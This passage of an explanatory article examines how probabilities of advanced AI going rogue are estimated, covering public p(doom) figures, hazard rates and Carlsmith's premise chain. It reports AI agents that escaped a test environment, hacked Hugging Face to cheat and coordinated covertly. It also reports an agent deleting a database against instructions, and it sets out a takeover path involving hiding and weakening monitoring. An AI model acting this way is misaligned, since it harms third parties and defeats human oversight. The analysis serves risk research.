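# Estimating the Probability That an Advanced AI Goes Rogue Before It Is Built

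## The dispute over the number, and what would count as meaningful confidence

An AI system goes rogue when it acts against the intentions of its developers and users in ways they cannot stop or reverse. The systems that people chiefly worry about do not exist yet, but researchers, company heads and forecasters have already estimated the danger. Such an estimate is informally called p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. That may mean human extinction, the collapse of civilization or a permanent loss of human control, depending on the speaker. There is no agreed procedure for making these estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview, describes each one as an individual's subjective assessment of factors such as how soon AI will advance and how hard it will be to align (to get a system to pursue what people intend).

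### The range of public estimates

Published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, often called p(doom), run from almost zero to almost one. Lists of these estimates put Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, at below 0.01 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and later won a Nobel Prize, has said 10 to 20 percent. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an explainer from September 2026, reports an estimate of 99.99 percent from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher at the University of Louisville.

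Sources report different figures for Yampolskiy's estimate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives 99 percent, Axios gives 99.99 percent, and TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* gives 99.999999 percent. All three sound nearly certain, but they put the chance of avoiding catastrophe at 1 in 100, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million respectively. The figure attributed to LeCun is the reverse of the one in Axios, a 1 in 10,000 chance that the catastrophe happens. Anyone who wonders how Yampolskiy can be so sure of doom has the same reason to wonder how anyone can be so sure it won't happen.

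Most other public estimates fall in between. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10 percent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction and has no time frame. The two figures are therefore not strictly comparable. The *List of p(doom) values* kept by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, warns that definitions differ and that time horizons are often missing.

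Several of these people treat their own numbers as rough. Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of such statements from If Anyone Builds It, reports that he puts the risk at more than 50 percent on his own view, and at 10 to 20 percent all things considered, including other people's opinions. The same collection quotes Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, as saying "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Lila Ibrahim, the same company's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that the probability is not zero and that anything beyond that would be guessing.

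### Where the figure of 0.01 percent comes from

LeCun puts the probability of an advanced AI eventually going rogue below 0.01 percent, or 1 in 10,000. This claim is the running example from here on, so the figure needs a closer look.

The figure circulates mostly on wikis and lists, with little sourcing. TechRadar reported in 2024 that LeCun puts the chances at under 0.01 percent, or less likely than an asteroid wiping us out, but the article doesn't quote him or identify when or where he said it. PauseAI's list has the same asteroid remark beside his name. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) took their estimates for *The Economics of p(doom)* from PauseAI's list, and they give LeCun's as "a confident 0%" in their text and under 0.01 percent in a table. The table also splits his total into four component probabilities. Growiec and Prettner say they guessed these to match the totals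 and that, as far as they knew, nobody had ever asked the experts for them, so the breakdown is no extra evidence for the figure.

None of this traces back to LeCun himself stating 0.01 percent. Field describes his view as "effectively zero", and Field's reference list includes a 2023 post by LeCun on X under the label "P(doom) < 1%", a ceiling a hundred times higher than 0.01 percent. In the September 2026 explainer, Axios reports that LeCun called any guess a wild one but added that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". That comparison is consistent with 0.01 percent, but also with 1 percent if he thought nuclear holocaust fairly likely. The 0.01 percent is therefore a figure that others attribute to LeCun, and someone may simply have converted the asteroid remark into a number.

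LeCun's reasons are easier to trace than his number. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that at a press event in Paris he called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous". He granted that machines would eventually outsmart people, but said they would still run in a data center with an off switch, and that people who realized a design was unsafe would not build it. He compared worrying now to asking how to make a turbojet safe in 1930, before anyone had invented it, and said engineers later made it extremely reliable. These arguments support a low probability, but they don't establish that it is 0.01 percent rather than 1 percent or one in a million.

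The claim is worth examining whoever first made it. The high estimates have to pass the same tests.

### What a probability means when the event happens once

A fair die shows a six with probability 1/6, and we can check this by throwing it 6,000 times and counting roughly 1,000 sixes. Probability in this sense is a frequency. Next year's election takes place only once, so someone who gives a candidate a 70 percent chance of winning is reporting a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. The first escape of an advanced AI from human control would also be a one-off event, so every number in this dispute is a credence.

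The fact that the event would be unique is not by itself an objection to the numbers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make perhaps the best-known case against p(doom) estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and even they largely accept that one can assign probabilities to unique events.

Many credences from the same person are easier to check than a single one. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about one in ten of the events given 10 percent should occur. This check is very slow for very low probabilities. If a forecaster correctly assigns a probability of 0.01 percent to each of 10,000 unrelated events, one of them will happen on average, and there is still a 37 percent chance that none will.

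A good deal of apparent disagreement comes from conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another is true. The definition is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

For a die, the probability of a six given that the throw is even is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. An AI that nobody builds cannot go rogue, so in this case

P(rogue) = P(built) × P(rogue | built).

If Anna thinks there is a 50 percent chance that anyone builds such a system, and a 10 percent chance that it goes rogue once built, her overall figure is 5 percent. If Ben says "10 percent" and means the conditional probability, he may agree with her on both estimates.

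The product in the running example can fall below 0.01 percent because the system will almost certainly never exist, because it would almost certainly behave if it did, or through some mixture of the two. LeCun grants that machines will outsmart people. If that is what makes a system advanced, the first factor is close to one for him, and his confidence must come almost entirely from expecting the system to behave.

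Estimates also depend on assumptions about how people will respond to the danger. Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, comments beside his entry on the group's list that the remaining 60 percent consists largely of "we can pause". His overall estimate is therefore about 40 percent, and it would be a good deal higher if he assumed that nobody pauses.

The last distinction concerns where the uncertainty comes from. Before someone throws a die, the uncertainty lies in the throw itself, and statisticians call it aleatory. Once the die has landed under a cup, the result is settled but the onlookers do not know it, so their uncertainty is epistemic. The probability of a six is 1/6 in both cases, but in the second someone can remove the uncertainty by lifting the cup. Much of the uncertainty about rogue AI looks epistemic, because researchers could presumably find out whether a given way of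 training produces a system that accepts being switched off. Accidents and political developments add some aleatory uncertainty.

A probability estimate does not show how much knowledge lies behind it. The sensible credence in heads is 50 percent both for a coin that a laboratory has tested and found fair and for a second coin of unknown bias. If each coin then comes up heads ten times in a row, the credence for the tested coin hardly moves, but someone who began by treating every possible bias of the second coin as equally likely should now give heads 11/12, or about 92 percent. Axios makes a related observation that at AI companies, a p(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. Such an estimate resembles the one for the second coin, while an engineer's 10 percent for the failure of a well-tested part resembles the one for the first.

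### Past cases, models and judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three ways in which a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic that a probability is right.

The inductive method estimates a probability from past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. The set of cases used is called the reference class. No single class is ever the correct one, and the choice matters more when the past cases are less like the new one. It hardly matters for a coin toss. For car accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, estimates might shift by 20 percent or so from one dataset to another, which insurers can tolerate. The choice is harder for political events. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro, which had no direct precedent, could still count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal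 from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction through AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the central uncertainties, which are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

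Estimating a probability by deduction requires a model of the world that both sides trust. Narayanan and Kapoor first illustrate this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a thief is hunting for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. Holmes can predict everything about the thief's search except which bust holds the jewel, so he can calculate the exact chance of catching him on a given night. Few real cases are this tidy, but asteroid impact comes close. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extrapolate to large impacts that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear weapons tests, together with some physics, then give the energy at which dust would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no such model for AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power a human-level system would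 need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor find the assumptions far shakier than those about asteroids, and these estimates do not address loss of control.

Asteroid impact is the only existential risk that Narayanan and Kapoor accept as calculable. The remark attributed to LeCun, that rogue AI is less likely than an asteroid impact, therefore makes an odd comparison between a probability with no calculation behind it and one that has been calculated.

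The remaining method is subjective judgement, in which the forecaster weighs whatever seems relevant and states a number. Narayanan and Kapoor call the results "feelings dressed up as numbers". In their view, the forecaster still needs past cases or a model to base the number on, but doesn't have to show them. They argue that a good track record, which could in principle make up for this, cannot do so here. Skill at forecasting elections or wars may not carry over to such a different event, and nobody can measure skill at forecasting very rare events from any realistic number of forecasts. The estimates also differ by orders of magnitude, even among people who spent months in the same forecasting tournament trying to persuade each other.

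They argue that all three ways fail for existential risk from AI, and that governments should not base policy on the numbers. They do not object to such forecasts as an academic activity or an aid to private decisions, and they allow that better evidence could change their conclusion. Their criticism focuses on high estimates because people cite those to support restricting AI development, and they deliberately leave aside why forecasters might guess too low. But if the three ways fail, an estimate of 0.01 percent is as unjustified as one of 10 percent. A commenter on the essay asked whether the uncertainty applies in both directions.

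### A working standard

By this report's own standard, a probability deserves meaningful confidence if it follows from stated evidence, if competent people working separately reach similar numbers, and if something observable could show it wrong. The first two conditions are similar to two of the dimensions of confidence that Narayanan and Kapoor take from a paper by Friedman and Zeckhauser: a sound basis in evidence and a narrow range of reasonable opinion.

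A number follows from evidence when a second person could recompute it from the same evidence using the same steps, and when different evidence would have produced a different number. The asteroid estimate meets this standard, but a percentage at the end of a list of reasons for optimism or alarm does not, however good the reasons are.

The important word in the second condition is "separately". The 0.01 percent figure appears in a news article, on wikis and in an economics paper, but these sources repeat the figure rather than independently agree on it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to one survey question about existential risk. The median answer was 10.0 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, whereas human answers to the same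 question had ranged from 0 to 100 percent. But language models learn from heavily overlapping bodies of human text, much of which presumably repeats the same few famous estimates, so their answers are poor candidates for separate estimates. "Near" can be defined loosely, so that 0.01 and 0.02 percent count as near each other but 0.01 and 1 percent do not.

A number that fails the standard may still be correct, as a guess may be. The failure of a high number is not evidence for a low one, or the reverse. If every number fails, people face deep uncertainty, meaning that they do not know or cannot agree on the right model, the probabilities in it, or even the full list of outcomes.

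The third condition requires an observation that could be made before the event itself, because a catastrophe would reveal too late that 0.01 percent was too low. Given LeCun's reasons, it would count against his estimate if a system got around a working off switch, or if a company built a design it knew was unsafe. Yampolskiy holds, according to TechRadar, that control becomes nearly impossible once AI is more advanced, so his estimate should fall if a method demonstrably kept control as systems grew more capable. If he still said 99.99 percent after seeing such a method work, that would mean his estimate had not depended on this argument.

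## Stating exactly which event the number is about

Nobody can check a probability against evidence without knowing which event it describes. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, showed how far one person's numbers can differ by answering several versions of the question at once. He defined AI takeover as AI systems ending up governing the world without sharing human values or caring much about people, and powerful AI as AI that can make human labor obsolete.

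| Event | Christiano's probability | How it divides |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that humans build, 7% later on, by AI that other AI builds |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths without a takeover, 15% other ways, such as a permanent dystopia |

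On these figures, most people survive in about half of the takeovers. Christiano's p(doom) could be 11, 20, 22 or 46 percent, depending on what the word is taken to mean. On a podcast he put the chance of a takeover with many or most humans dead at maybe 10 to 20 percent, which fits the 11 percent in the table. Al-Sibai quoted him in full in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, but the headline gave only the upper figure and called the event an apocalypse.

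Christiano says readers should treat his numbers as having half a significant figure, and that he might answer 33 percent one day and 66 percent the next. The gap between 20 and 22 percent is therefore meaningless, but most of the gap between 11 and 46 percent comes from which event each number describes.

### Weak and strong rogue events

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, were taking a test of their hacking skills in an isolated environment. (An agent is an AI system that carries out many steps towards a goal with little supervision.) The agents got out onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in an attempt to cheat on the test. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack before knowing who was responsible.

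Commentators disagreed about whether the agents had gone rogue, and Scientific American published both answers on the same day. Cameron (2026) used the word without reservation in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, quoted the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward as saying "It's not gone rogue", because the agent did what OpenAI had asked, by cheating. In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools added that people had decided to switch off safeguards. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, rejected the label because it draws investigators away from the company's decisions.

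Much of this is an argument about blame, and a probability can leave blame open. OpenAI may have been careless, and its agents may still have done something that nobody there wanted. The trouble for the estimate lies in the definition of going rogue as acting against people's intentions "in ways they cannot stop or reverse", because it does not specify for how long. Nobody stopped the agents before they broke in, but people regained control afterwards. It helps to separate two events:

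- In a **weak rogue event**, an AI system gets around limits that its developers or users set, with real effects. They fail to stop it in time, but they can still regain control.
- In a **strong rogue event**, one or more AI systems act against the intentions of their developers and users, outside anyone's control, and there is no clear path to regaining it.

The attack on Hugging Face was a weak rogue event, so the probability of at least one such event is already 100 percent. The claim of less than 0.01 percent could be true only if it is about strong rogue events.

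Ordinary mistakes should not count even as weak events. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) rebuilt reported AI agent incidents offline and found that most of those with real harm involved no attacker. The agent missed an ordinary hazard while doing its task. When tested in the rebuilt situations, agents based on five current models repeated the mistake in 18 to 33 percent of runs. Counting these mistakes would measure how reliable agents are, which is useful to know but is a different question from whether they go rogue.

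Official definitions of loss of control are split in much the same way. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI defines it as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The full text, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), also lists possible sources such as deception and self-replication but sets no threshold of harm. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires that AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that today's systems arguably meet the EU definition already. Their example is a coding system that wiped a company's production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The International AI Safety Report's definition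 would not cover that case, because regaining control was simple.

Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organization Apollo Research propose three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as their example. They reviewed 130 works and found only 12 scenarios concrete enough to place on this scale, four of which ended in extinction. The scale is weak for present purposes because it uses estimated economic damage as a proxy for both severity and duration. A permanent takeover that left people alive and fairly prosperous would be a strong rogue event, but it has no obvious place on the scale.

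*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization and permanent disempowerment as separate endpoints, and notes that people could be permanently disempowered while remaining materially well off. Extinction needs the longest argument of the three, because the argument has to explain both why nobody intervenes successfully and why no group of survivors anywhere adapts.

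People can lose control of AI without any system going rogue. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities by more than 100 conference participants, includes under loss of control both cases in which AI systems actively undermine human control and cases in which people passively cede it. Governments and companies could gradually hand over decisions until they cannot take them back, even if no system ever disobeyed. An estimate for loss of control should therefore be at least as high as one for strong rogue events.

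This matters for the figure attributed to LeCun, because the accompanying remark compared AI to an asteroid wiping us out. That sounds like extinction, which is a narrower event than a strong rogue event. Someone who puts extinction at 0.01 percent and expects at least half of all strong rogue events to leave survivors must put strong rogue events at 0.02 percent or more. The running example is therefore a stronger claim than the one LeCun may have had in mind.

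How near the Hugging Face attack came to a strong event is a matter of judgement. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* discusses how much such incidents support the stronger claim. Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators, is unusually alarmed. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. "Halfway" here describes the agents' behaviour, including their cooperation and deceptiveness, not a 50 percent probability. In her account of what could follow, agents would still have to stay hidden inside an AI company, draw newer models into their group and weaken the monitoring until they controlled how the company builds its later systems. The attack is decent evidence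 that agents will get around limits to reach a goal. It is much weaker evidence about whether people could lose control for good, since they regained it on this occasion.

### What "eventually" adds up to

The running example is the claim that an advanced AI will almost certainly never go rogue, however long we wait. Many other estimates have an end date or leave it unclear. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* compared two statements from 2017. The careers organization 80,000 Hours put the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence at 1 to 10 percent "within the next 100 years". The commenter guessed that at least 80 percent of safety researchers at several leading organizations would put the risk of a permanent and drastic loss of future value through unsolved safety problems above 10 percent, with no end date. Both could be right, since the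 second event has longer to happen and covers different outcomes. Even Christiano's list mixes time periods. His 46 percent is for the ten years after powerful AI, but it includes all of his 22 percent for takeover, part of which is for a takeover "some day further down the line".

The hazard rate makes the effect of time visible. It is the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard rate h stays the same, the probability that the event happens within t years is

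P = 1 − (1 − h)^t.

Here (1 − h) is the chance of getting through one year safely, and getting through t years means doing so t times in a row. With a hazard rate of 0.01 percent a year, P is about 1 percent after a century and 63 percent after 10,000 years. For any constant hazard rate above zero, P approaches 100 percent as t grows. An estimate of "0.01 percent" is therefore a very different claim if it means 0.01 percent a year than if it means 0.01 percent ever.

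For the total to stay below 0.01 percent for ever, the hazard rate has to fall, and fast. Suppose that it halves every decade. While the numbers are this small, we can simply add up the yearly probabilities:

10h + 10h/2 + 10h/4 + … = 20h.

If the annual rate is h in the first decade and halves every decade after that, the total is 20h. To keep the total below 0.01 percent, h must be below 0.0005 percent a year, or 1 in 200,000. Starting at 0.01 percent a year would give a total of 0.2 percent, twenty times the limit. If the rate halves only once a century, the total is 200h, and h must be below 1 in 2 million.

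The hazard may well fall as engineers gain experience, as in LeCun's turbojet comparison. Stix and colleagues expect pressure in the other direction because, as AI systems become more useful, even companies and governments that are careful at first will gain more from giving the systems wider permissions and more sensitive work. They add that nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction, and conclude that once AI has enough capability and access, "every deployment is a roll of the dice". They consider it implausible that society would never face at least a bounded loss of control.

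The comparison with dice depends on each deployment bringing a separate chance of disaster, but part of the danger may come from a single unknown fact. Imagine a 1 percent chance that the usual way of training advanced AI has a hidden flaw. If it does, the hazard rate is 1 percent a year, and if it doesn't, the hazard rate is zero. The probability of disaster is still 0.01 percent in the first year. After a century the total is 0.63 percent, and it never rises above 1 percent, because there is a 99 percent chance that the flaw doesn't exist. Waiting longer adds less risk in this example than under a constant hazard, so "eventually" alone doesn't show that disaster is certain. But the total still ends up a hundred times higher than the 0.01 percent allowed in the running example. To keep it within that limit, we would need to be 99.99 percent sure that the flaw isn't there.

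### One system or all of them

"An advanced AI" might mean one particular system or any system that anyone ever builds. If each of n systems has a probability p of going rogue and they fail independently, the probability that at least one of them does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

This is the same formula as before, with systems in place of years. If p is 0.01 percent for each system, the probability that at least one goes rogue is about 1 percent for a hundred systems, 9.5 percent for a thousand and 63 percent for ten thousand. To keep the total for a thousand systems below 0.01 percent, each would need a probability below 1 in 10 million.

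The number of people able to build a rogue AI also matters. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Yoshua Bengio defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. He argues that once a recipe for such a system is widely accessible, one person or a few people who want to destroy humanity would be enough. He claims only that a rogue AI could be built, not that somebody will build one. LeCun replies that people will not build a design they know to be unsafe, but this would have to be true of everyone with the means to build it. For the estimate, Bengio's scenario counts as a rogue event only if the system also acts against its maker's intentions. If a murderous user gets exactly the behavior they asked for, that is misuse.

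Real systems are unlikely to fail independently, because companies run many copies of one model and different companies train their models in similar ways. Sienicki and Sienicki note that failures can become correlated when essential institutions depend on shared models. According to Cotra, agents in the Hugging Face attack that should have worked in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them joined in.

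The hidden flaw from the previous example shows how correlation affects the numbers. Suppose a thousand systems are trained the same way, again with a 1 percent chance that the method is flawed. Each system has a 1 percent chance of going rogue if the method is flawed and no chance otherwise, so the probability for any single system is still 0.01 percent.

| | Independent failures | Shared flaw |
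|---|---|---|
| At least one of 1,000 systems goes rogue | 9.5% | 1% |
| At least five go rogue | less than 1 in 10 million | about 1% |

Correlation between systems makes it less likely that at least one goes wrong, but far more likely that several go wrong together. This matters when estimating strong rogue events, because people can probably switch off one misbehaving system and use the others to repair the damage, but not if the others have the same flaw. A good safety record for one system is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people need to know whether the whole family of systems is sound.

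### Conditional on what

How likely a system is to go rogue once built depends on what people do about safety, and models that multiply a chain of premises have to fix such conditions at every step. With invented numbers, suppose that the chance is 0.1 percent if serious safety work continues and 5 percent if it stops, and that there is a 90 percent chance that it continues. Then

P(rogue | built) = 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%.

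Most of this total comes from the unlikely case in which the work stops. With the same 5 percent, the chance of the work stopping would have to be below 0.2 percent to keep the total below 0.01 percent, even if continued work removed the danger completely.

Some people object that "if safety work stops" doesn't describe anything real. An estimate of asteroid risk can leave out human action because asteroids come whether or not we act. Climate researchers can also describe a future without mitigation fairly clearly, since a company usually gains nothing for itself by cutting its emissions. But AI wouldn't exist without human action, and a future in which companies make it more capable but no more controllable seems unrealistic, because customers want a product that does what they ask. On this view, there is no clear baseline for measuring the risk, so the estimates lose their meaning.

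The objection is right that capability and control overlap. *The Singapore Consensus* similarly says that society will reject autonomous agents without "some credible means of making them safe". But it notes that certain safety advances offer little competitive edge, which suggests that companies might neglect them if they thought only of sales. Customers mostly punish failures they can see, and they are less able to judge whether a system would still accept being switched off after becoming much more capable. The wish for a good product also doesn't protect anyone from systems that are not yet products. According to The Korea Times, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running with reduced guardrails because OpenAI thought they were safely contained.

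A forecaster doesn't need a zero-safety baseline. One option is to compare two policies that people could adopt, such as leaving safety tests to the companies or requiring outside tests before release. Each policy gives a conditional probability, and a decision-maker needs the difference between the two. The other option is to forecast, without any baseline, what will happen given everything people are likely to do, including taking precautions.

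The running example is a forecast of the second kind. It is the claim that, given whatever precautions people actually take, the probability of at least one strong rogue event by any advanced system at any time is below 0.01 percent. Someone who believes this because they expect people to reject unsafe designs cannot use the figure to argue that nobody needs to check designs for safety, since the probability might be much higher without the checks.

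## Building the number from a chain of premises

Few people have much feel for the probability of a strong rogue event taken whole. It is easier to judge the things that would have to happen on the way to it, such as somebody building a capable enough system and everybody then failing to stop it. A forecaster can estimate these one at a time and multiply. For three steps A, B and C, the definition of conditional probability gives

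P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B).

The equation is always true, but the estimate can be wrong if people put the wrong numbers into the equation or leave out other routes to the same outcome that skip one of the steps.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote while working at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. He focused on what he calls APS (advanced, planning and strategically aware) systems. These outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they would gain from having power over people. Carlsmith hypothesizes that such a system will by default have a reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any objective. Under this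 hypothesis, a system with an objective that people didn't intend will work against anyone who tries to correct it.

Carlsmith asked how likely this is to end in an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Range among reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 10–90% |
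| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 20–100% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 0.1–90% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 10–95% |
| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 0.5–95% |
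| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50–100% |

Carlsmith's six numbers multiply to 5.1 percent.

Most of the argument is in premises 3 to 5. Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any situation, because current training selects for good results on a measurable test and does not control objectives directly. But developers would only need a system that behaves well in the situations it actually meets. He is much less sure how difficult that is, and thinks that training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. The argument also requires a dangerous system to look good enough to deploy. Such a system might pretend to be safe, but only some systems would have a reason to pretend, and people will be watching for it.

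Carlsmith expects that once dangerous but tempting systems exist, the less careful companies will use them and the rest will feel pressure to follow. He gives premise 4 a 35 percent chance of being false, largely because warning shots, or smaller failures, might lead people to respond in time. He gives premise 5 only 40 percent because a trillion dollars in damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from the disempowerment of everyone.

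He asks readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". His low and high values for each premise gave totals from about 1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He regards the product as a lower bound because somebody might build such a system without a strong incentive, for example out of scientific curiosity, and he would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent without giving new values for the premises. Doubling premise 5 to 80 percent would produce that increase, but so would smaller changes to several premises.

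Later work has mostly kept Carlsmith's structure. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) uses its own list of claims, including one that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use, but matches the list to his premises. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates searched two internet forums for models of AI risk that gave a probability for every step. The eleven he found were Carlsmith's model and ten reviews of it.

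### One chain, twelve reviewers

Twelve people published reviews of Carlsmith's report with probabilities of their own. Their overall estimates of catastrophe by 2070 run from 0.00002 percent, by the philosopher David Thorstad, to at least 77 percent, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI alignment. The second figure is almost four million times the first. Between them are 0.4 percent from Ben Garfinkel, 9 percent from Neel Nanda and 65 percent from Daniel Kokotajlo, among others. (The ranges in the table omit an anonymous reviewer who skipped one premise and may have misread another.)

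In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares also went quickly through the six premises, so his estimates can be compared directly with Thorstad's. They are close on whether the systems will be possible by 2070, with Thorstad at 75 percent and Soares at 85. But Soares gave premise 3 a probability of 90 percent and Thorstad gave it 0.1 percent, and on premise 5 Soares gave 95 percent and Thorstad 0.5. These two premises alone make Soares's total about 170,000 times Thorstad's, and the other four multiply that difference by 18.

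Thorstad wanted a more positive argument that power is useful for nearly any objective, and he doubted that disempowerment would be permanent. Soares thinks the main obstacle to taking over the world is thinking well enough. His example is a system that designs nanomachines and pays people over the internet to do the lab work. He also expects abilities to jump as the quality of thinking improves, so he thinks it unlikely that a system could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone. Carlsmith replied that technologies usually improve gradually. The first airplanes flew a few hundred feet, and it took time before airplanes could cross the Atlantic.

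The chain does well on the first condition of the working standard for meaningful confidence, since anyone can recompute the product and see which input matters. It fails the second condition badly, because the reviewers were competent and had all read the same report but still disagreed widely.

### What 0.01 percent requires

Every catastrophe in Carlsmith's chain includes a strong rogue event. If the probability of strong rogue events is below 0.01 percent, his product has to be below 0.01 percent too. Six equal premises would each have to be below

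0.0001^(1/6) ≈ 21.5%.

Some of the premises can't plausibly be that low for the running example, though the figure sounds modest because none of them has to be nearly impossible. With no deadline, premise 1 should be close to certain, at least for LeCun. Premise 6 drops out because a strong rogue event counts whether or not it causes a catastrophe. The remaining four premises would then have to average 10 percent.

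For premise 2, even 10 percent looks much too low. Carlsmith's reason for doubt was that collections of specialized systems might do the work without any of them planning or understanding power. But companies have since built agents such as the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Those agents don't show how much strategic awareness the most useful systems will need, but it is hard to justify a 90 percent chance that there won't be strong incentives to build systems that plan and understand power. If premise 2 is also nearly certain, premises 3, 4 and 5 have to average 4.6 percent.

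No measurement gives a figure for premise 3. The Hugging Face attack is an example of a useful agent being easier to build than a reliable one, though the agent was running with reduced guardrails. This example hardly justifies an estimate of 40 percent, let alone 90, but it doesn't support 4.6 percent either.

LeCun's argument that people won't build a design they know to be unsafe seems to bear on premise 4, but it is weakest in the cases where it would have to work. By that point in the chain, we are already assuming that dangerous systems look attractive, and their makers may not know that they are dangerous.

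The case for a low probability is strongest at premise 5. People regained control of the agents in July 2026, and Carlsmith points out that serious nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power. He can imagine AI failures of growing severity that people still contain. But he can also imagine systems with long-term goals that behave well for years after deployment because open power-seeking isn't yet worth the risk of being caught. Past recoveries provide little evidence about whether people could contain such systems.

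If someone accepts Carlsmith's figures for premises 3 and 4 and treats the first two as certain, the probability of premise 5 has to be below 0.04 percent, or about 1 in 2,600. That would mean people were almost certain to regain control after AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power.

Two of the twelve reviewers, Thorstad and an anonymous academic computer scientist, gave totals below 0.01 percent. Both gave premise 5 less than 1 percent. Replacing Thorstad's figure for either premise 3 or premise 5 with Carlsmith's 40 percent leaves Thorstad's total below 0.01 percent, while replacing both raises it to 0.7 percent. A confident defense of the running example therefore requires evidence that one or two premises are very unlikely to be true, not just general scepticism spread evenly over the chain.

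### Premises that have moved since 2021

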